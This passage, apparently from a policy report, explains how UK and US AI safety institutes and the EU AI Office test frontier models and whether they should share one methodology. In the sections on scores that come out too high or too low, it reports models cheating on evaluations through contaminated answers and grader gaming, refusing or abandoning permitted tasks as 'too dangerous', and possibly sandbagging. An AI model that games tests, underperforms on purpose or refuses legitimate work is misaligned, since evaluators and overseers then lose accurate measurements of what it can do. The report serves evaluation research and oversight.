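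After the runs, staff read transcripts, using software to help choose which ones. Reading them often changes what the score means, and sometimes leads the testers to fix a task and run it again.

The results can go to the developer, the government and the public. They are most useful to a developer before release, when it can still change the model or its safeguards, and the institute sometimes tests that early. In November 2025, for example, it described tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In government, the National Cyber Security Centre is an obvious user of results on hacking, and it has published advice with the institute on using AI for defence. The public gets a blog post or a paper with the main scores and the set-up. The institute keeps some of its tasks private, partly to keep them out of training data.

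### CAISI's method and the test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI has tried to write down its method for others. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, meaning fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. The draft has a glossary and three parts, on defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at companies and outside testers, and following it is voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. The Network's best practice document of July 2026 builds on the draft.

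The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, followed the same three stages. The centre set out to measure how far the most capable Chinese model lagged behind American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, it used nine benchmarks from five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the full set in advance, so it couldn't drop the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the nine were held out, so developers couldn't easily have trained on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language.

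CAISI ran the model on rented processors with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It then repeated one of DeepSeek's own published tests, a set of hard science questions, and got a matching result. This is a sensible check that takes little work, because a score far below DeepSeek's would probably have meant a fault in CAISI's set-up.

The scores depended heavily on the benchmark. DeepSeek V4 got 96% or 97% on each of the three mathematics tests, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench it got 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. To combine such different results, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

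p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The centre fitted these numbers to the results, weighting each field equally, and scaled the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. So if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 was close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. Training on public benchmarks and the choice of fields may each explain some of the difference, but the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects. The formula also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability in every field. This assumption fits DeepSeek V4 badly, since it beat Opus 4.6 on all the mathematics tests but scored 199 points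 lower overall.

UK AISI later measured the lag of DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model on hacking alone and got four to seven months. Both institutes may be right, because there is more than one correct way to measure how far behind a model is. A researcher can publish all the results, but an official applying a rule about models "within six months of the frontier" would have to pick one.

### Scores that come out too low

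Every agent evaluation has to stop at some point, and until recently the choice of stopping point seemed to matter little, because older models got stuck early and more tokens only added cost. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each ran a selection of its private hacking tasks on models from before November 2025 and on models released that month. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

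The newer models kept improving with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from UK AISI, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

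An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost around $7,800 for one model, which is too little to justify a government or a large AI company stopping early. Costs rise quickly on the hardest tasks, however. The study's evidence was also fairly narrow. It covered only hacking, and the institute couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the framework around them.

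AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from the summer of 2026, dealt with the first limitation. It reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but that on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A larger budget seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

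The follow-up also showed that one of the institute's headline numbers, a doubling time of 4.7 months for time horizons in hacking, was partly a product of the token limit. The best models had a time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. UK AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes between them. It is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result.

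This error is the best argument for research evaluation in the institutes' record, because it was in a setting that most testers treated as a detail. It also affects CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4, which allowed 1 million tokens per attempt on PortBench and the hacking tasks. CAISI weights its tokens, so the two limits aren't directly comparable, but its limit still looks low. A higher limit could have moved the eight-month estimate in either direction.

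A score can also be too low because the model didn't try. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show how to detect this from the logs in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Most of them work at UK AISI, one works at CAISI, and the others are from universities and testing organisations such as METR. In their example, they ran Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, ten times, for 400 attempts in all. The model did worse than they had expected.

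The researchers first decide what the analysis is for, then put the logs into a database, and then read some of them, though they admit this third step is tempting to skip. In several failed attempts, the model had refused to take an important action because it was "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. The researchers searched for words like "sorry" to see how common this was, but the search missed many refusals because models refuse in many different ways.

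They therefore narrowed the question to refusals (step four) and had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups (step five): no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without saying so, and outright refusal. In step six they compared its labels with a person's, and 99% matched. The check also revealed a kind of evasion that the definitions didn't cover, in which a model called the task unsolvable and stopped. After fixing the definition, they could use the results (step seven), for example by rerunning the attempts that had ended in a refusal.

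The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers labelled the transcripts themselves. That is defensible for refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise, but it wouldn't be enough for deception, where people disagree about what they are seeing. Dubois and colleagues list much of this as unsolved, including how many transcripts a person should check and how much the automatic labels vary between runs.

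### Scores that come out too high

In late 2025, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman described the opposite problem, cheating, which CAISI had found by searching its logs of past evaluations. They say a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the tester built it. They leave open whether the model "knew" it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

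CAISI sorted the cases of cheating into two groups. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. For instance, some models crashed a server by a generic method when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. To find such cases, CAISI gave several language models the transcripts, the intended solutions, and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. People then checked the cases the models flagged.

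| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The first three rates would barely change a score, but the last could add almost five points, enough to put a model over a threshold. Cheating also varied between models. On Cybench, NIST lists three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for its o3 and none for nine other models, so a comparison would have favoured the models that looked up answers.

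The instructions were partly at fault. CAISI had never told models that they couldn't look up the Cybench answers. On CVE-Bench it had made the opposite mistake and banned all additional information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program and read its code. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests now run offline, hacking tests allow only certain websites and software packages, and the prompts state the rules more exactly.

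The same review showed that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. CAISI learned this by reading other testers' transcripts, since the benchmark's documentation didn't make clear whether internet access was allowed. Two institutes could have reported scores on this benchmark for months without noticing that they had tested models under different conditions.

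UK AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking tests and found it in all of them. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include failed attempts, while CAISI counted only successes, so they don't show that cheating became more common. The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. UK AISI found no clear link, but NIST's *Background* cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks.

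The institutes don't yet use the same terms. NIST treats cheating as a threat to external validity, while *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which builds on the joint paper, treats whether a score reflects real ability as a question of internal validity. The disagreement is small, but anyone writing a common standard would have to settle it.

### What the institutes disclaim

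The institutes' reports make modest claims. In the joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 tasks about flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage in about 20 tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes these as "preliminary evaluations on a small set of public and private benchmarks" and cautions that the simulated network "lacks active defenders and defensive tooling" and doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gets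 it inside and directs it to attack.

The institutes give similar warnings in their other work. In the budget study, UK AISI says its samples are "too few to precisely estimate true success rates". It describes its trend in time horizons as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". NIST says the kind of test that AI 800-2 covers "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

The Kimi K3 report neither certifies the model as safe nor calls it too dangerous to release. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, four days after the report came out. The report mentions this date but doesn't say whether Moonshot should go ahead, even though the testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

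### How research serves policy

These reports serve political as well as scientific aims. NIST says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises the centre's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, warns that the models' weaknesses and censorship may endanger US national security. It also compares how widely people use Chinese and American models, and usage has more to do with trade rivalry than with what a model can do.

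CAISI can answer a political question honestly. In the 2026 evaluation, it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that must have been unwelcome in Washington. Politics probably has more influence on which models CAISI tests and what it publishes than on its findings. The Kimi K3 report appeared a month after the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The report's text gives the scores of the two Chinese models by name but refers to their American competitors only as a group.

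The government also chooses subjects for new tests. It picked chemistry for the first benchmark from Scale AI's research agreement with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale released the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either harmless or harmful work. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the government has to "make the policy decisions" itself.

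Both institutes also depend on agreements with the companies whose models they test. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. The same day UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft covering high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Such agreements give testers access that an outsider wouldn't get, but they also give testers a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

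UK AISI has since begun advising companies on how to work. On 12 October 2026 it published the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would develop them with industry. No company has to follow this advice. But the AI Office has to judge whether a provider's evaluation was state of the art, and advice from an institute that has run so many of these tests would be useful evidence.

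## The arguments for one shared methodology and for sharing only part of it

The two kinds of evaluation can already share some material, such as UK AISI's advice to companies, but people disagree about how much more they should share. Supporters of a single methodology start from the idea that a measurement is sound or unsound regardless of how it is used. Others reply that a test's design should depend on its purpose, so institutes should share only part of their methodology. Both ideas are largely right, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

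### The case for one methodology

A flawed method does the same damage whether a regulator or a researcher uses it. The eight leaked strings in the imaginary hacking test would inflate the score in both cases. UK AISI's old token limit made models look weaker than they were, which would have misled an official setting a legal threshold at least as badly as it misled forecasters.

The regulator and the research institutes also describe a good evaluation in much the same terms. Appendix 3.1 of the Code, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider's evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites the same appendix in a footnote in its *Best Practice*, which its members completed in July 2026.

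Duplicate testing wastes the time of specialists who are hard to find, and the AI Office's evaluation unit and CAISI are both small. If UK AISI has already built an expensive simulated network, the AI Office gains little by building a second one to measure the same skill. Thurnherr and colleagues thought that UK AISI's tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could be particularly useful to the Office and to providers trying to show compliance. Signatories of the Code recognise the savings from sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. They may also be able to rely on international standards for the parts of the Code those standards cover.

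Comparable results would also be easier to trust. Suppose the AI Office announced a score of 81% for a model that had scored 62% in London. A minister couldn't tell which figure to believe unless both teams had recorded their tools, prompts and token limits in the same way. UK AISI expects agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

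#### A taskforce to write the standards

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed plan for a common method, predates the Code. It proposed a standing EU body of independent researchers to write standards for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) and revise them regularly, for example every twelve months. The same standards would guide providers testing their own models, the AI Office testing a model under Article 92, and outside experts working for the Office.

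The bad practices they cite would mislead any reader of the results. Meta, for instance, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content, but didn't account for users removing the safeguards, which anyone with a copy of the model can do cheaply. Researchers and regulators would both learn little from that test about the real danger.

The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators and audit finished evaluations, including the AI Office's own. The model for this is the American board that oversees company auditors. Regulators rarely volunteer to have another body check their evidence, but a completed audit would help a provider that has three weeks to contest a score.

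The Code now includes three of the four aims that Paskov and colleagues set for an evaluation. It omits portability, the ability of different institutions to run the same evaluation on their own computers without much extra engineering. Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, partly provides this. But if a provider has written its 100 hacking tasks for its own internal software, the AI Office may have to rebuild the set-up before it can rerun them, and any difference in the score might then come from the rebuilding.

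The plan relies on EU standards spreading abroad. Other governments and their institutes might adopt them, or companies might follow them everywhere to avoid testing twice. The first route looks harder now than it did in 2024, since CAISI takes part in the Network partly to promote American interests. The second is more plausible because the EU is a large market for a company to give up. Paskov and colleagues cite estimates that put its share of the AI market between 15% and 22%.

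#### A report that other regulators can read

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) also relies on companies' interests, but asks for much less. A company preparing its Model Report can write it only for EU regulators or in a form that other regulators can use too. If every government has its own template, the company may have to prepare five packages. If the European package is cheap to produce and acceptable elsewhere, companies will probably use it everywhere, even where no law requires it.

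Christoph therefore wants the AI Office to set the minimum contents of an evaluation summary: the model version, who tested it and with what access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. For adversarial testing, the summary would also have to give the time available and the constraints on the testers. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read the summary and decide whether the evaluation was good enough, without repeating it. Each regulator would keep its own safety standard.

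This is a practical idea, though Christoph doesn't estimate what the five packages would cost and concedes that the argument works best for countries that import AI. Countries that want an AI industry may prefer to pay more for their own system because it builds local testing skills. Britain and the United States, whose institutes matter most here, could well be among them.

Christoph wants to standardise how testers report an evaluation but leave them free to choose how they run it, because different methods may reveal different risks. This is one of the best arguments for a common European approach, and it supports sharing only part of a methodology.

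### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published eight points that the Network's members agree on. Testers should decide in advance what an evaluation is for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and match the amount of elicitation to the purpose. They should check their results for mistakes, describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state how uncertain the results are, and consider how models behave in different languages and cultures.

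Any competent tester would accept these eight points, whatever the purpose of the test, but they leave much of the method unspecified. Two teams could follow all eight and still score the same model at 35% and 62% on the same tasks, because one wrote a better prompt. The scope of the agreement is also slightly unclear, because the British post presents the points as a consensus on AI evaluations in general, while NIST announced them as practices for automated evaluations.

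The same post lists five open questions, which show the difficulties more clearly. How should testers assess a whole AI system, including the software around the model? What should they do first when money and time are short? What should they keep secret? How flexible should a template for reports be? And should an evaluation rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?

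EU providers that follow the Code can't leave the last of these questions open, because they must model how each systemic risk they identify could come about, using methods that are at least state of the art. The Network's members, including the EU, haven't agreed that every evaluation needs such modelling. They have a fair reason, since comparing two models on a public mathematics test doesn't measure a risk. The question about templates matters for Christoph's proposal, which needs a fixed list of contents. The participants agreed that templates are useful but not on how strict to make them.

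The July document is much more specific. The Network tells testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, the exact version of the code and all the settings. If they change a prompt or a scoring rule, they should write down what they changed, why, and what difference it made. These rules would help an AI Office official prove a case as much as they would help a scientist check a result, and they take little effort to follow.

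Some of the other rules have bigger drawbacks. Under the document's rules, as in UK AISI's elicitation protocol, testers use separate tasks for tuning and for the final score, so that they don't fit their prompts to the questions they will report on. As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. For the 100 hacking tasks, that might mean 3, 75 and 22. A score of 62% on 22 tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 82%, compared with 52% to 72% when all 100 tasks were used.

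A researcher might accept the wider range for a first look at a new model, but it is of little use to an official who has to decide whether the model is above 50%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a smaller share is enough for tuning when the set of tasks is large. The official could therefore follow the principle and still need several times as many tasks as the researcher.

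### The case for sharing only part

The strongest argument for sharing only part of the methodology comes from the Network itself, which says that the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows", including the choice of benchmarks, the scoring and the way testers report the results.

Scoring shows how large the effect can be. Take again the model that always solves 50 of the 100 hacking tasks, never solves 30 and solves the other 20 six times out of ten. The tester now gives it five attempts at every task. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn the logs into a score:

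| What counts | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all attempts | 50 + 20 × 0.6 | 62 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 50 + 20 × (1 − 0.4⁵) | about 70 |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 50 + 20 × 0.6⁵ | about 52 |

A researcher comparing this year's model with last year's would probably use the average score. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a regulator worried about attacks has good reason to count every task the model ever solves. A security company that wants to leave the model working unattended cares about the tasks it solves every time. All three scores are correct, but if a rule set the threshold at 65, the model would be above it when counting every task it ever solves and below it on the other two measures.

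Institutes could still share plenty in that example, because all three scores come from the same logs. If the tester keeps every attempt, anyone can recalculate the result for another purpose. Elicitation is harder to adjust afterwards. The logs of a test under ordinary settings can't show what the model would have done with better tools and fifty times as many tokens, so a regulator who wants to know what a determined attacker could do has to run the test again.

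The Network recommends roughly this division. It advises testers to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same whenever they compare models, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. Using the same prompt for every model makes a comparison look fair, but the prompt may suit one model and confuse another, which makes the comparison nearly useless for finding out how dangerous the second model could be.

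According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to begin by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They can then run a light test to see whether anything justifies a deeper one. This is sensible for a regulator, but it suits exploratory research less well. For example, UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings, and no decision depended on the result.

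#### Four ways of working together

The brief by Thurnherr and colleagues sorts the work of the AI Office and UK AISI by how closely the two should cooperate. In collaboration, they work on a problem together. In coordination, each adjusts its work to fit the other's. In communication, they tell each other what they have found, without expecting the other to act on it. In separation, they work independently.

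The brief proposes that UK AISI and the AI Office coordinate most evaluation work. They would develop consistent ways to measure and report performance, agree on who tests which models, and meet regularly to discuss what the results mean. UK AISI could lead on new methods, and the AI Office could turn proven methods into standards and build them into its procedures. The brief also suggests joint testing once the Office has the staff for it. Tests that depend on secret information would stay separate.

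Thurnherr and colleagues suggest keeping exploratory research on future trends separate too, for security and so that each side can set its own strategy. They don't claim that research needs a different way of testing, so their suggestion doesn't support the view that it needs its own methodology. They also advise that the two bodies could align how they measure a risk and still set different thresholds, because a threshold depends on how much risk a country will tolerate.

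The brief also has a good reply to the complaint about duplicate work. Where a method is uncertain, Thurnherr and colleagues see value in both institutes interpreting the results separately. Any mistake in a shared methodology would affect every institute that used it. If every institute had copied UK AISI's old token limit, all their results would have been too low, and the agreement between them would have made the error harder to notice.

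Paskov and colleagues, who support common standards, also warn that standards could discourage evaluators from experimenting with new methods and create a false sense that the risks are under control. They want the taskforce to identify the kinds of evaluation for which a standard wouldn't improve safety.

Fully separate methodologies don't seem to have any prominent supporters. The best argument for them is probably that companies may stop cooperating with a research institute if its results can lead to fines. That is a reason to control who receives the results, but the institute and the regulator could still test in the same way.

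### How much the Network's document covers

The July document is the closest thing the institutes have to a shared methodology. The Network wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators, such as companies that test models for businesses, and deliberately limited it to existing automated evaluations, most of which measure what a model can do. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to decide what a result means.

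The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers far more, as the table shows. For uplift studies, the Network refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which borrows practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology.

| Method or step | Place in the Code | Place in the Network's document |
|---|---|---|
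| Question-and-answer sets | Example | Covered |
| Benchmarks | Example | Covered if they already exist and software scores them |
| Task-based evaluations | Example | Partly covered; for agents, the Network says many of its practices apply but leaves the special problems to other guidance |
| Red-teaming and other adversarial testing | Example, though the AI Act itself requires adversarial testing | Left out, even when automated |
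| Human uplift studies | Example | Left out, with a reference to RAND |
| Model organisms | Example | No guidance |
| Simulations | Example | No guidance |
| Proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests on classified material | Example | No guidance |
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Required | No guidance |
| Tests of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do | Among the things an evaluation may need to assess | Left out |
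| Deciding whether the measured risk is acceptable | Required | Left out, with all other interpretation of results |

The two documents also use "open-ended" differently. The Network uses it for evaluations whose questions have many possible correct answers, such as a request for an essay that a second model then grades, while the Code uses it for testing that searches for unexpected behaviour. A provider could run thousands of the first kind without doing any of the second.

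A provider's full assessment before release needs several of the methods that the Network leaves out. Automated evaluations can be part of that assessment, but the Code also gives them as an example of the lighter checks that providers run during development, which don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. The Network's most detailed advice is therefore on automated evaluations, which sometimes fall under the Code's least strict requirements.

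The Network calls its advice *Best Practice*, but Measure 3.2 of the Code requires the "state of the art", which is a higher standard. According to the glossary reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, "best practice" in the Code means the methods that providers generally accept as the best available. A provider that only followed the Network's advice might therefore fall short, unless a simpler method was enough to rule out the risk conclusively. The advice is probably more useful as a minimum. For example, a provider that tuned its prompts on the same tasks it used for its reported score would have trouble defending that score.

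In at least one situation, automated benchmark results can determine which duties a provider has. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already been through the full process only if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there is no other reason to think it more dangerous. The provider then doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release or publish a summary of its Model Report. The two scores must be compared fairly. If the old model scored 62 with 50 million tokens per task and the new one scored 60 with 2 million, the new model may well be more dangerous. The Network's advice on consistent scoring, settings and records would be very useful here.

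### Disagreement or a first step

Most of the gaps look like unfinished work. The Network started with automated evaluations because new third-party evaluators will probably run those first, and it says the missing areas "may be addressed in future publications". UK AISI calls the document the Network's first guidance and expects more, particularly on agents. Members also have earlier work to build on. UK AISI and CAISI have tested a model together and helped write a common method for reading logs, and CAISI has published draft guidance on measuring uplift.

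But they may be too slow. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and finished the document about seven months later. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete almost triples in that time. Tests of agents and of unexpected behaviour have the least shared guidance, and tests of this kind revealed last summer's incidents.

The silence on interpretation may last longer. The Network kept some of the NIST draft's advice on analysing results, such as stating uncertainty, but ruled interpreting them out of scope. It more likely did so because the members' duties differ over interpretation than because it ran out of time. Ten governments could agree on how to count the tasks a model solves without agreeing on what should happen next. If a model solves 62 tasks, UK AISI can publish the number with a warning about the small sample. Under the Code, a provider has to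 decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for things like weak elicitation, and the AI Office may have to judge that decision.

So far, nothing in the Network's document would stop the AI Office and the research institutes from sharing their scoring rules, logs and report formats. They are more likely to disagree about how rigorous a test must be before anyone can act on its results, and about whether to keep a test repeatable when the testers would rather improve it. They also have different reasons to publish their methods or keep them secret. Even if they settle these differences, governments would still have to decide whether one body, or one set of results, can serve both research and enforcement.

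## How much rigour each purpose demands

The Code requires a provider's full assessment before release to be based on evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". Its glossary and third appendix set out what this involves, including sample sizes and testers' qualifications.

### What the Code counts as rigour

The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of how a provider can show internal validity. Most are familiar experimental practices, such as using large enough samples, measuring statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference), keeping test data out of training, reading transcripts, and rerunning the evaluation with different prompts. If people label the outputs, the provider can report how often the labellers agree. A less familiar example is checking how well the model can evade oversight.

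The Code's examples for external validity are mostly about describing the test. A provider can document the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world, which is easier than making the test realistic. In the imaginary hacking test, the provider could disclose that security staff were missing without simulating any. The definition is stricter, because it requires results good enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, but the Code doesn't specify how close the match has to be.

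Appendix 3.2 sets a high standard for elicitation by requiring the provider to use at least state-of-the-art techniques. These must reduce the risk that testers miss what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by doing badly on purpose ("sandbagging"). OpenAI points out in its advice on third-party evaluations that the software around an agent can even affect how well it recovers from mistakes.

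At a minimum, the provider must match the tools the model will have in ordinary use and the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse it. Those skills depend on which attacker the provider assumes. The Code's rules on model theft describe a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If the provider assumed the same group in its hacking scenario, a tenth of that budget would pay for about 10,000 attempts at $10 each, the cost of UK AISI's longest runs. Making one cheap attempt per task would fall far short of that.

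Appendix 3.4 covers people and resources. The testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, and the Code suggests a PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work as evidence. They must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need computing power, engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score, and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. An official can check these things quite easily by counting days and reading CVs. UK AISI, by contrast, has to negotiate its time and access with the developer.

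### Scientific terms in a legal text

The Code defines internal validity as results "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". A scientist would read this as an aim, but a lawyer might take it literally and ask whether a provider that ran 200 tasks fell short because it could have run 2,000. Almost every evaluation would fail on that reading.

In EU law, the principle of proportionality limits such demands. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply it to model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that they don't speak for it. A regulator can require an evaluation only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable evaluation is realistic, tied to the risk, able to detect changes in performance, and sound as a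 measurement. It is necessary if no less burdensome test would be as informative, and balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the regulator learns.

Three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws differ in rigour and cost. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which section of code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with that help probably can't find and exploit such flaws in the real world, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, which gives better statistics, and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require the cheap test first and the others only if the model does well. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also recommends saving the costly tests for models that have passed a capability threshold.

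This order is sensible if failures reflect a real lack of ability. A model that refuses or hides its ability also fails the least burdensome test, so somebody has to read the transcripts before testing stops there. Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good method for weighing what a test reveals against its burden. EU courts usually give regulators some discretion over complex technical questions, which would help the Office defend a reasonable choice. UK AISI doesn't have to justify its choices in this way, so its staff can run all three out of curiosity if they can pay for the computing.

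### From an estimate to a yes or no

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider defines its own systemic risk tiers. For each of the four risks that every provider must consider, the tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider also chooses a safety margin and must justify it.

Suppose a provider's tier begins at a success rate of 20% on a certain kind of hacking task. Its model solves 30 of 200 independent tasks, or 15%. (The example is invented.) The model looks safely below the tier, but 200 tasks are only a sample, so the provider calculates a 95% confidence interval. The simplest method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate p̂:

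p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

With p̂ = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval runs from 10.1% to 19.9%, just below the tier.

The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate p that is compatible with the score, calculating the standard error from p rather than p̂. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The score of 15% is only 1.77 standard errors below 20%, so 20% is plausible. The interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, which includes the start of the tier.

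A researcher would shrug at the difference. Most statistical advice favours Wilson anyway.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the Wald confidence interval shrinks to zero width when a model solves every task or none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that Wilson intervals contain the true value more reliably. But statisticians haven't settled on one method. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds Wilson much more accurate than Wald but prefers Agresti–Coull, while *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that Wilson and Jeffreys do best.

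The provider could also argue that only the upper limit matters, since nobody minds if the model is weaker than it looks. That leads to a one-sided calculation, with a different answer again:

| Calculation at 95% confidence | Result | Wholly below the 20% tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, two-sided | 10.1% to 19.9% | Yes |
| Wilson, two-sided | 10.7% to 20.6% | No |
| Wilson, upper limit only | At most 19.6% | Yes |

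A compliance rule has to fix the method, the confidence level and the number of tasks before the test starts, because anyone who chooses the calculation after seeing the score can choose one that gives the outcome they want.

The rule must also cover inconclusive results. With 200 tasks and the two-sided Wilson interval, 28 or fewer successes put the model clearly below the tier, 52 or more put it clearly above, and anything in between is inconclusive. A cautious rule would treat the model as having reached the tier unless the whole interval is below 20%. Some harmless models would then be treated as having reached it. A model with a true rate of 15% would be placed below the tier only about four times in ten with 200 tasks, but eight times in ten with about 470, so the provider has a good reason to run a bigger test.

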